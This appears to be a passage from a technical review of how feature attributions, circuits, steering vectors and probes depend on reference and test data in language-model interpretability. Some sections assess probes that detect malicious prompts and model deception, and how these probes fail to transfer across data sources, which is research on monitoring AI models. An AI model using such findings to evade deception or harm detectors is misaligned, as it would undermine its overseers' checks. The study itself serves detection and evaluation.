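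Using more reference rows reduces disagreement between explanations, but not always by enough. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, found much less sensitivity, with very similar SHAP values and rankings for 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. But it compared feature importance for the model as a whole, and averaging over many predictions can hide changes in individual explanations. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) drew ten reference sets for one test example from each of four time-series datasets, and found that KernelSHAP was the most sensitive of the six methods it compared.

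Sampling noise is small in the moderation example. If 2% of all posts contain identity terms, the share in a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the attribution of 0.294 typically varies by about 0.004. That could change the order of two nearly tied features, but it is much smaller than the drop to 0.03. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) accounts for this kind of noise by measuring how much the attributions move when nothing has changed, which is a sensible check to make before concluding that the data caused a difference.

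### Integrated gradients and the baseline input

Integrated gradients, another attribution method, uses a single reference input, called the baseline. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages how sensitive the output is to feature i along the way. It then multiplies this average by the distance the feature has moved. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). (Circuit researchers use related scores for components inside a model.)

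In a linear model, the sensitivity is w_i at every input, so the attribution is w_i × (x_i − x′_i), the same as the SHAP value with one reference input. The identity term therefore gets 0.3 if the baseline is a post without an identity term, and 0 if the baseline post also contains one.

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, however much the model relies on it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where researchers commonly use a black image as the baseline. A dark lesion barely differs from black, so it gets almost no attribution even if it is the reason for the diagnosis. The paper also compares two other baselines, one of uniform noise and one of random noise centred on the image. It tests them on models with adversarial training, which makes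 models robust to small deliberate changes in the input. On the example images, these models had more coherent attribution maps under both baselines, so the choice between the two did not change this conclusion.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, recommends a baseline that contains no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. A baseline that produces a score of zero is not enough. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions that use this picture as the baseline might reflect the alteration. For text, the paper recommends replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros.

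The choice of path from the baseline to the input also affects the attributions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, point out that a straight line introduces an image's broad structure and fine detail at the same rate, so the attributions can pick up noise from the detail. Their path separates the difference between the baseline and the input into components and adds the largest first, so it also depends on the baseline. The attributions from both paths add up to f(x) − f(x′) and differ only in how they divide that total among the pixels. Kim and colleagues report cleaner attribution maps with their path, but note that the mathematical argument for it does not show that the attributions are faithful.

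### Standardise the reference data, or choose them for the question?

One view is that everyone should use the same neutral reference, so that the choice no longer affects the results. This works well in the moderation example. When the reference is a post with neither a slur nor an identity term, the identity term always gets an attribution of 0.3, its weight in the model.

It works because zero means absence in this model, but many features have no such neutral value. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that adds up its four inputs. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), an all-zero reference gives attributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 reference points drawn at random between 0 and 10, all four attributions are negative, because each input is below the reference points' average of about 5. Geada and colleagues note that zeros are the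 intuitive choice only to someone who already knows how the model works.

A standard procedure for selecting reference data doesn't solve this problem either. If two companies use the same moderation model and each takes 100 random posts from its own platform, one may report 0.294 and the other 0.03. A procedure can also give stable results that differ from those for the full data. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, k-means, which summarises the training data by a small number of typical points, greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features found with k-means differed from those found with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

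A different view is that every attribution explains why a model gave one output rather than another, and that researchers should choose reference data to fit the comparison they want to make. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, where they discuss explanations for people refused a loan. Because the full training data may include applicants in quite different circumstances, they recommend comparing each person with similar applicants whom the model accepted. In one example, a feature seemed to protect the applicant against rejection when the reference was the whole training set, but it became the main reason for rejection when the reference was a set of similar accepted applicants.

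For the moderation example, suppose that the system removes posts scoring 0.25 or more. Four sets of reference posts then answer four different questions about the removed post:

| Reference posts | With identity terms | With slurs | Identity attribution | Slur attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts from the platform | 2% | 1% | 0.294 | −0.005 |
| Posts from a forum about religion | 90% | 1% | 0.030 | −0.005 |
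| Posts that the system allows | 0% | 0% | 0.300 | 0 |
| Posts that the system removes | 50% | 60% | 0.150 | −0.300 |

The third row explains why the system removed this post and not others, which is what the post's author is most likely to ask. All the allowed posts score 0, so this explanation doesn't depend on how common identity terms are on the platform. The second row explains why the post scores higher than the average post in the forum, but the difference is very small.

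This view explains the example best, but it also leaves room for abuse. A company that wants to downplay the role of identity terms can report the second row without stating anything false, and whoever supplies the reference data can deliberately distort the result. Readers therefore need to know what the reference data were, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report them.

It is also unclear how similar the reference inputs should be to the input being explained. *VARSHAP* (2025) argues against broad reference data because distant inputs can affect the explanation. In its experiment, changing how the output depended on the features within a distant group of inputs turned one feature's attribution for an unrelated point from positive to negative. Reference data near the input would reduce this effect, but if they are centred on the input, every feature of a linear model gets an attribution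 of zero, as in the comparison by Herren and colleagues.

The choice of reference data may hardly matter in practice as long as the reference sets come from the same distribution, and Geada and colleagues provide some support for this. For a model of Californian house prices, they got very similar attributions from a random sample, a k-means summary and all 16,512 training examples. Only reference data chosen to have the lowest predicted price gave a very different explanation. This seems to conflict with the k-means results of Hwang and colleagues, but the changes in attributions were small there too, though large enough to reorder the features.

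In the moderation example, this view is right about two random samples from the same platform, whose attributions would typically differ by less than 0.01. But it doesn't help anyone choose between the platform and the forum. If the model is non-linear, theview also requires the samples to be similar in more than their averages, and it is less reliable for rankings than for the attributions themselves. The case for standardising is strongest when someone compares two systems, or two versions of one system, because different reference posts could make them appear to differ when they don't.

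The choice of reference input can also affect the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared explanations based on eight ways of filling in absent features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. Three versions, including the conditional and counterfactual ones, raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. An explanation may therefore make people more confident without improving their decisions.

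### What an outsider can run

KernelSHAP works with query access, but it also needs reference inputs and many queries. It makes one query for each combination of a coalition and a reference input, so explaining one decision with 1,024 coalitions and 100 reference posts takes 102,400 queries. A numerical score is also much more useful than only a decision to remove or keep a post, because the score often changes when the decision does not.

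LIME, another method that needs only queries, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The original version uses training data to decide how to alter numerical features. For cases without training data, Geada and colleagues built a version that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of each feature's value. Its explanations therefore describe only how the system responds to very small changes.

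Conditional filling also needs only query access, but it requires enough reference data to estimate which features occur together. The approach Albini and colleagues recommend requires similar inputs with a different outcome, which an auditor can look for by querying the system with candidates. Integrated gradients requires the model's gradients, which ordinary query access does not provide.

An auditor who suspects that identity terms raise a post's score can start by querying the system with the post about the mosque and an edited version, "My club is holding a bake sale". In the example, the scores differ by 0.3. The edited post is the only reference input, so the auditor needs no data from the platform. In a non-linear system, however, the difference may depend on the rest of the post, so the auditor would have to repeat the test on many posts and decide which ones to include.

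## Experiments that change the data: circuits and interventions

An auditor who compares the post about the mosque with an edited version measures how one word affects the output. Researchers with access to the model's internals can use a similar pair of inputs to measure how a component affects the output. This method, called activation patching, underlies most research on circuits, and its results depend on which pairs the researchers choose.

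### Patching one pair of sentences

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The clean sentence begins "The book on the table" and needs a singular verb. The corrupted sentence begins "The books on the table" and needs a plural one. The researcher measures M, the probability that the next word is a singular verb minus the probability that it is a plural verb, in three runs:

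1. The model reads the clean sentence, and M is 0.7.
2. The model reads the corrupted sentence, and M is −0.6. The researcher saves the activations of every component.
3. The model reads the clean sentence again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one and lets the later components compute as usual. If M is now 0.3, the component's score for this pair is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

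The sentences differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural, so the score measures how much information about that difference the component passes on. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the singular verb.

Most circuits consist of connections between components, and even the language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Scoring every connection exactly takes two runs per connection for each sentence pair, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 pairs, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients. A common method, EAP-IG, adapts integrated gradients to these connections, with the corrupted sentence as the baseline.

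The researcher then averages each connection's score over a dataset and keeps the connections with the largest averages. A small change in the data can therefore change the circuit. If the last connection kept has an average of 0.050 and the next one has 0.049, replacing a few sentences in the dataset could reverse their ranking and change which one is kept.

To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model with clean activations inside the circuit and corrupted ones everywhere else. Faithfulness is the share of the original effect that the circuit recovers:

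faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(corrupted)] / [M(full model) − M(corrupted)]

In the example, a circuit with M = 0.44 has a faithfulness of (0.44 + 0.6) / (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.8.

### Resampling, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to measure how much circuits change with the data in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The first of their three tasks was subject-verb agreement. In the second, indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the third, Greater-Than, it should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45.

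They changed the data in three ways. They resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement (a bootstrap), so each new version repeated some prompts and left out others. They also generated new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts. For each change, they measured the overlap between circuits (the Jaccard index) and the circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit and the full model give different answers.

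| Change to the data | Overlap, all tests | Error, all tests | Overlap, shared tests | Error, shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The "all tests" columns give the paper's own averages, which are not quite comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. The "shared tests" columns average the five combinations of model and task that all three changes cover. In these columns, new datasets and paraphrases produce nearly the same error, while resampling produces even more error than in the "all tests" columns.

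This result is strange because resampling keeps the kind of prompt the same, while paraphrasing changes it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. They found that in GPT-2 small, the exact score of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean across inputs. With EAP, a simpler gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

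But sampling noise should affect new datasets too. The averages from two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. Larger new datasets would have steadier averages, but the paper doesn't report the sizes. Paraphrasing may also introduce less noise if the paraphrased prompts keep the same names and years.

The errors also suggest that the datasets differ in some other way. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on indirect object identification, the average error was 0.69 under resampling and 0.22 with new datasets. A circuit found without resampling also had an error of 0.69, so resampling probably did not cause the high error.

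That circuit had only seven connections, so replacing two of them reduces the overlap to 0.56. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small had a single connection, which every resample reproduced, and this perfect score raises the average.

The study therefore shows that a researcher with one dataset could easily have found a different circuit with another sample. It doesn't show that circuits tolerate paraphrasing better than resampling. Méloux and colleagues say the instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since some of the instability may come from noise that better methods could reduce.

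The circuits found also depend on the reference data. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made the corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the numerical representations of the words, with strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of around 0.2. Circuits found with weak and strong noise may differ because the components that respond to a small disturbance are not necessarily those that respond to a large one. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, they also compared replacing activations with average values and replacing them with values from the corrupted prompt. The two resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.96 for subject-verb agreement but only 0.57 for Greater-Than.

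### Different templates, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the noise from resampling from the effect of wording. They reduce the noise with a new scoring rule, CEAP. Both EAP-IG and CEAP divide the path from the corrupted to the clean input into steps. EAP-IG treats an activation as if it moved equally far in every step, while CEAP uses the distance it actually moved:

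EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average sensitivity

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation × sensitivity)

Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the output's sensitivity to it is 0, and by 1 in the second, where the sensitivity is 1. Its true contribution is 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average sensitivity, which gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, whereas EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

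One experiment drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, keeping sentence templates separate, and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped across datasets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

Wording still affected the circuits found with the better rule. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed by template for the other tasks and in another model, Pythia-160M.

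These templates differ in more than wording. The verb that follows "The senators like to watch television shows and" has to agree with "senators", near the start, whereas the verb that follows "The teachers the parent" has to agree with the last word, as in "The teachers the parent likes". A model can handle the second case without carrying information forward from an earlier word, so it could plausibly use different connections. This may account for part of the gap between the groups.

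Overlap was well above zero in some of the models tested. In a set of small models trained on computer code, the average overlap between templates was between 0.21 and 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of all connections, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the circuits differed but shared far more than chance would produce. Even the models with mostly zero weights, which tends to make circuits more compact, used different circuits for different templates.

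Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express the task in countless templates. They also warn that an intervention based on known templates may fail on a new one. As an example, they apply the circuit from the prompt about the senators to the prompt about the teachers and the parent, whose own circuit has an overlap of 0.13 with it. On the teachers prompt, the full model scores the correct verb form 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but with the senators circuit it scores the wrong form 0.22 higher.

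They interpret this as the circuit pushing the output in the wrong direction. But everything outside the circuit has corrupted activations, which already favour the wrong verb form, so a borrowed circuit that did nothing would also give a negative score. Without the score for the corrupted prompt, the example shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it reversed the effect.

### Different circuits, the same work

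*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. In its main task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are. The researchers varied how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. They found circuits in five Pythia models by testing connections one at a time and removing those that barely affected the output. With three independent datasets per condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

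They compared the overlap between circuits from the same band and from different bands, and then tested each circuit on inputs from every band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
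| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The frequency band only slightly affected which connections the method selected. In Pythia-1.4B, even two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. But a circuit's accuracy was almost the same on other bands as on its own.

Accuracy depended on the direction of transfer, which these averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, but a circuit found using only common words would still work less well on rare ones.

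Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were useful across bands rather than specialised for that one. The researchers tested this by adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band.

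On their own, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. A larger core, containing every connection shared by at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models except the smallest. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference.

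A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off attention disrupted only copying, and switching off another type of component disrupted only the memorised rule. The usual tests detected this difference in all six. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

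This positive control shows that the tests can detect a large, deliberately created difference in a small model, but they could still miss a subtler one in a pretrained model. For the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The method also keeps or removes a connection at all word positions at once, so it would miss a difference between two bands that use the same connection at different positions. It does not examine individual features within a component either.

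A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Connections specific to one band provided 94% to 99% as much benefit on other bands as on their own, and only one of the five models had a statistically significant advantage on a circuit's own band (1.9 points).

### Sentence structure and word frequency

The two papers are compatible. Wu and colleagues change the sentence structure, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changes the words and keeps the structure fixed. A model might well process rare and common subjects the same way but need different connections when the subject appears elsewhere in the sentence.

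They also use different tests of whether circuits are the same. Wu and colleagues mostly compare which connections the circuits contain, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that a difference in connections doesn't establish a difference in function. But the overlap between its own circuits was never close to zero, so its results don't show that the template groups in GPT-2 small work in the same way. Showing that would require testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts.

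Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests of this kind on three models. They made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. On Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

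These results support Wu and colleagues' warning that a circuit may fail on a new kind of prompt, but not the stronger idea that every template has its own mechanism. A circuit that transfers in only one direction may contain the other circuit's mechanism along with something extra. Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

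A circuit that works on two kinds of prompt may combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately. Neither of those separate circuits worked on the other task. Only 28% of the combined circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits, while 70% appeared in just one.

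The shared core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would therefore be weak evidence of a single mechanism by itself, because a core assembled from several conditions could contain more than one. The transfer of circuits from single bands is better evidence. Mixing may also help explain why Méloux and colleagues found stable circuits after paraphrasing, while Wu and colleagues found large differences between individual prompts. A circuit averaged over several templates can stay much the same as long as the mix of templates does, even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

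Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for individual prompts in five models and measured what share of their parts appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but 3.9% when they were single neurons, so a study of single neurons can make two examples of one task look unrelated. The large parts were not specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own (the average difference was 0.7 percentage points). A study of large parts can therefore make different tasks look alike.

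The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another scoring method and found that the two methods' circuits for the same task, made of the larger parts, had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Comparisons between datasets are therefore informative only if the method and the type of part stay the same.

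### Averages that hide reversed effects

Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in a circuit score. Research on steering vectors shows that even a clearly positive average can be misleading. Researchers steer a model by adding a fixed direction to its activations to make some behaviour more likely. This direction is often the difference between two group averages, which also serves as a simple probe.

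Suppose that steering raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8, so the intervention appears to work even though it backfires on 40% of inputs. The researcher has to look at individual inputs to notice this.

Real steering vectors behave much like this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors built with different types of prompt, using 250 examples to fit each vector and 500 to test it. Overall, every type raised the desired answer's score relative to the other answer's, on average, but 29% to 43% of examples moved in the opposite direction. In the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half the examples moved in the opposite direction, and the average effect was negative for some types of prompt.

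*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traces some of these reversals to the format of the answers. In some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No", or whether it was labeled "A" or "B". Balancing these formats in the fitting data did not prevent this. In other datasets, the format explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

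The fitting data can give some indication of whether steering will be reliable. Each pair of examples produces its own difference in activations, and the 2025 study found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the average direction also stabilizes with fewer examples in datasets where steering works well. With enough examples, the average may stabilize in the other datasets too, but the individual differences can still point in different directions, so a stable steering vector can still steer the model the wrong way on many inputs.

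## Methods for measuring dependence on test data

A researcher with a single finding can't repeat every experiment described so far, but most of those experiments include a test that works on its own.

| Test | What it varies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | Which examples from one dataset the analysis uses | The original inputs and a way to repeat the analysis |
| Leaving out whole datasets | The source of the evaluation data | Several labelled datasets, and activations for refitting the probe |
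| Full matrix | The sources of both fitting and evaluation data | The same |
| Reversed confounder | How the target property relates to a suspected confounder | New inputs and the detector's scores on them |
| Random-label control | The labels | Activations for refitting the probe |
| Word-count baseline | What the classifier reads (words instead of activations) | Labelled text, but no access to the model |
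| Frozen and refitted probes | Whether the probe changes with the condition | Activations and labels in every condition |
| Variance decomposition | Several design choices at once | Enough computing time for many refits |

Someone with only query access can still bootstrap an error rate or score a system on inputs that reverse a confounder.

### Redrawing the same data

To bootstrap a result from n inputs, a researcher draws n of them with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the inputs on average. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on many such samples and reports how much the results vary. For an error rate, the reported measure could be the standard deviation. For a circuit, it is usually the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of resampled circuits (100 resamples give 4,950 pairs).

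Resampling the test data measures sampling noise. If an auditor finds 20 errors in 400 posts, the error rate is 5%, and it will typically vary by about 1.1 percentage points between resamples. A second system with an error rate of 6% may therefore be no worse than the first.

A bootstrap can't reveal a confounder that is present throughout the dataset, because every resample is drawn from the same inputs. It can also understate the noise. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 sentence templates, nearly every resample will contain all 20, so the result will look stable even if it depends heavily on the choice of templates. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts avoids this.

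### Changing the source of the data

With several datasets, the researcher can leave out each one in turn:

score(i) = PERF(probe fitted on every dataset except D_i, evaluated on D_i)

Fomin's study of malicious prompts shows why an ordinary test set is not enough to measure dependence on test data. Six of the datasets had official test sets, on which a probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997. This was as high as under cross-validation, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the prompts used to fit the probe. When Fomin left the whole dataset out of the fitting data, accuracy was lower on all six, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

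Fomin computed the overall AUROC of 0.912 for unseen datasets by pooling scores from many probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. The best threshold for raising an alarm varied widely among these probes, so some of the drop from 0.996 may reflect differences in the probes' scoring scales rather than poor ranking within each dataset.

Averages over datasets can hide large effects. David and Fomin tested an instruction to read carefully. On Llama, it made no difference on average, but it helped on two datasets and lowered the AUROC on another from 83 to 63. Some of their datasets contain only malicious prompts, for which an AUROC is undefined, so they ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against the same pool of benign ones.

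Leaving out datasets also shows which parts of a probe depend on a particular source. Fomin divides each feature's weight after an omission by its weight in the full probe, and keeps the lowest ratio:

retention = min over i of [weight without D_i / weight with all datasets]

Retention is the fraction of a feature's weight that remains when one dataset is left out, so a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 has a retention of 0.05. Of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. That cutoff is arbitrary, and the share of features below it rose from 14% to 56% as Fomin raised the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7.

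If the makers of the datasets all used similar methods, the measured drop will be smaller than the drop in real use. Fomin also warns that the procedure doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the detector.

An invented example shows how the numbers fit together. A researcher has 1,000 requests from a question site, 1,000 from a chat service and 1,000 from a forum. Harmful requests make up 95% of the first dataset, 50% of the second and 5% of the third. The researcher pools them, fits a probe on a random two thirds and gets an AUROC of 0.98 on the rest. Leaving out one dataset at a time gives an average of only 0.65. To find out why, the researcher also fits a probe on each dataset alone and scores it on all three, which gives the full matrix:

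| Fitted on | Scored on question site | Scored on chat service | Scored on forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question site | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Chat service | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Forum | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| The other two datasets | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

(Where a probe meets its own dataset, the score comes from held-out examples.)

The 0.98 supports the conclusion that the probe will rank further requests well if they come from the same three sources in the same proportions. It is weak evidence that the probe detects harm, because a probe that recognised only the source would reach 0.90 by giving high scores to the question site, medium scores to the chat service and low scores to the forum.

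Given the 0.65, the probe will probably do much worse on a fourth source. A lack of fitting data can't explain the drop, because both procedures fit the probe on 2,000 requests. But 0.65 is a poor forecast for any particular source, since the three values behind it range from 0.40 to 0.80. Each probe separates the requests in its own dataset almost perfectly, so the activations contain information about the labels, and the 0.65 doesn't show that the model fails to represent harm.

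In the matrix, probes transfer well between the question site and the chat service but rank forum requests worse than chance, and the forum probe ranks requests from the other two sources worse than chance. Either some feature of the requests accompanies harm on the first two sources and harmlessness on the forum, or the people who labelled the forum had a different idea of harm. The researcher would have to read some of the requests to find out which.

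The last row is worth including because varied fitting data can help a probe transfer.

### Testing for a suspected shortcut

A set of harmful questions and harmless commands can show whether a probe responds to harm (an AUROC near 1) or wording (near 0). A value near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the probe may respond to neither property or to both about equally. Adding harmful commands and harmless questions resolves this ambiguity, because the researcher can then hold the wording constant by calculating one AUROC among the commands and another among the questions.

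This test needs only the detector's scores, but researchers have to check that the new inputs reverse the confounder. For example, von Klinski and colleagues used instructions that demand false answers and confirmed that the models assigned the demanded answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two options.

A word-count baseline can reveal shortcuts in vocabulary without a suspicion about any particular word. A common version, naive Bayes, gives each prompt the score

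log(share of harmful prompts / share of benign prompts) + Σ log[P(word | harmful) / P(word | benign)]

with one term in the sum for every word in the prompt. If "tell" makes up 2% of the words in harmful prompts and 0.5% of those in benign ones, each "tell" adds log 4 to the score. For a fair comparison, both classifiers need the same split of the data, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, where word counts did nearly as well as the probes.

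When a classifier trained on word counts does much worse than the probe, vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's success, though length or tone still might. The comparison is most informative on a dataset that neither classifier was trained on. If the word-count classifier fails there and the probe doesn't, the probe probably uses something beyond vocabulary.

### Control tasks with random labels

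Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself and so reveal little about the model. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

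A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network tagged 97.3% and 92.8% correctly, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

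*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, with no help from the model's representations.

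A probe that relies on a confounder can be as selective as one that relies on the target property. High selectivity therefore does not by itself show that a representation encodes that property, contrary to what Barez and colleagues write.

Control tasks also work better for words than for whole prompts, as Belinkov points out. A probe can reuse a memorised tag when a word recurs, but few prompts recur. A probe trained on randomly labelled prompts will therefore usually score near chance on new ones, and subtracting that score from the score of a probe trained on the real labels adds little information.

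*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds a suspected confounder into its controls. Its probes use an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching in that state will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than position. Researchers could control for prompt length in the same way, by shuffling labels among prompts of similar length.

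### Frozen probes, refitted probes and design choices

A researcher comparing a model under several conditions can score a frozen probe and a refitted one on the same evaluation data in each condition. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the labels can still be read from the activations, but not along the original direction. If the refitted probe fails and the frozen one succeeds, as in Jayabahu's experiment with differently worded instructions to deceive, the refitted probe has probably learned a different property. If both fail, the information may be absent, or a linear probe may be unable to read it.

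Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard deception probe averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, while probes fitted on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. Honest and deceptive answers were therefore easy to separate within nearly every dataset. But the refitted probes were trained and scored on examples from the same source, so they may have relied on its quirks, as the probe that scored 0.98 in the invented example may have.

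The arithmetic of a variance decomposition is easiest to follow with only four probes, built from two instruction pairs and two sets of facts:

| | Facts A | Facts B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Instructions 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

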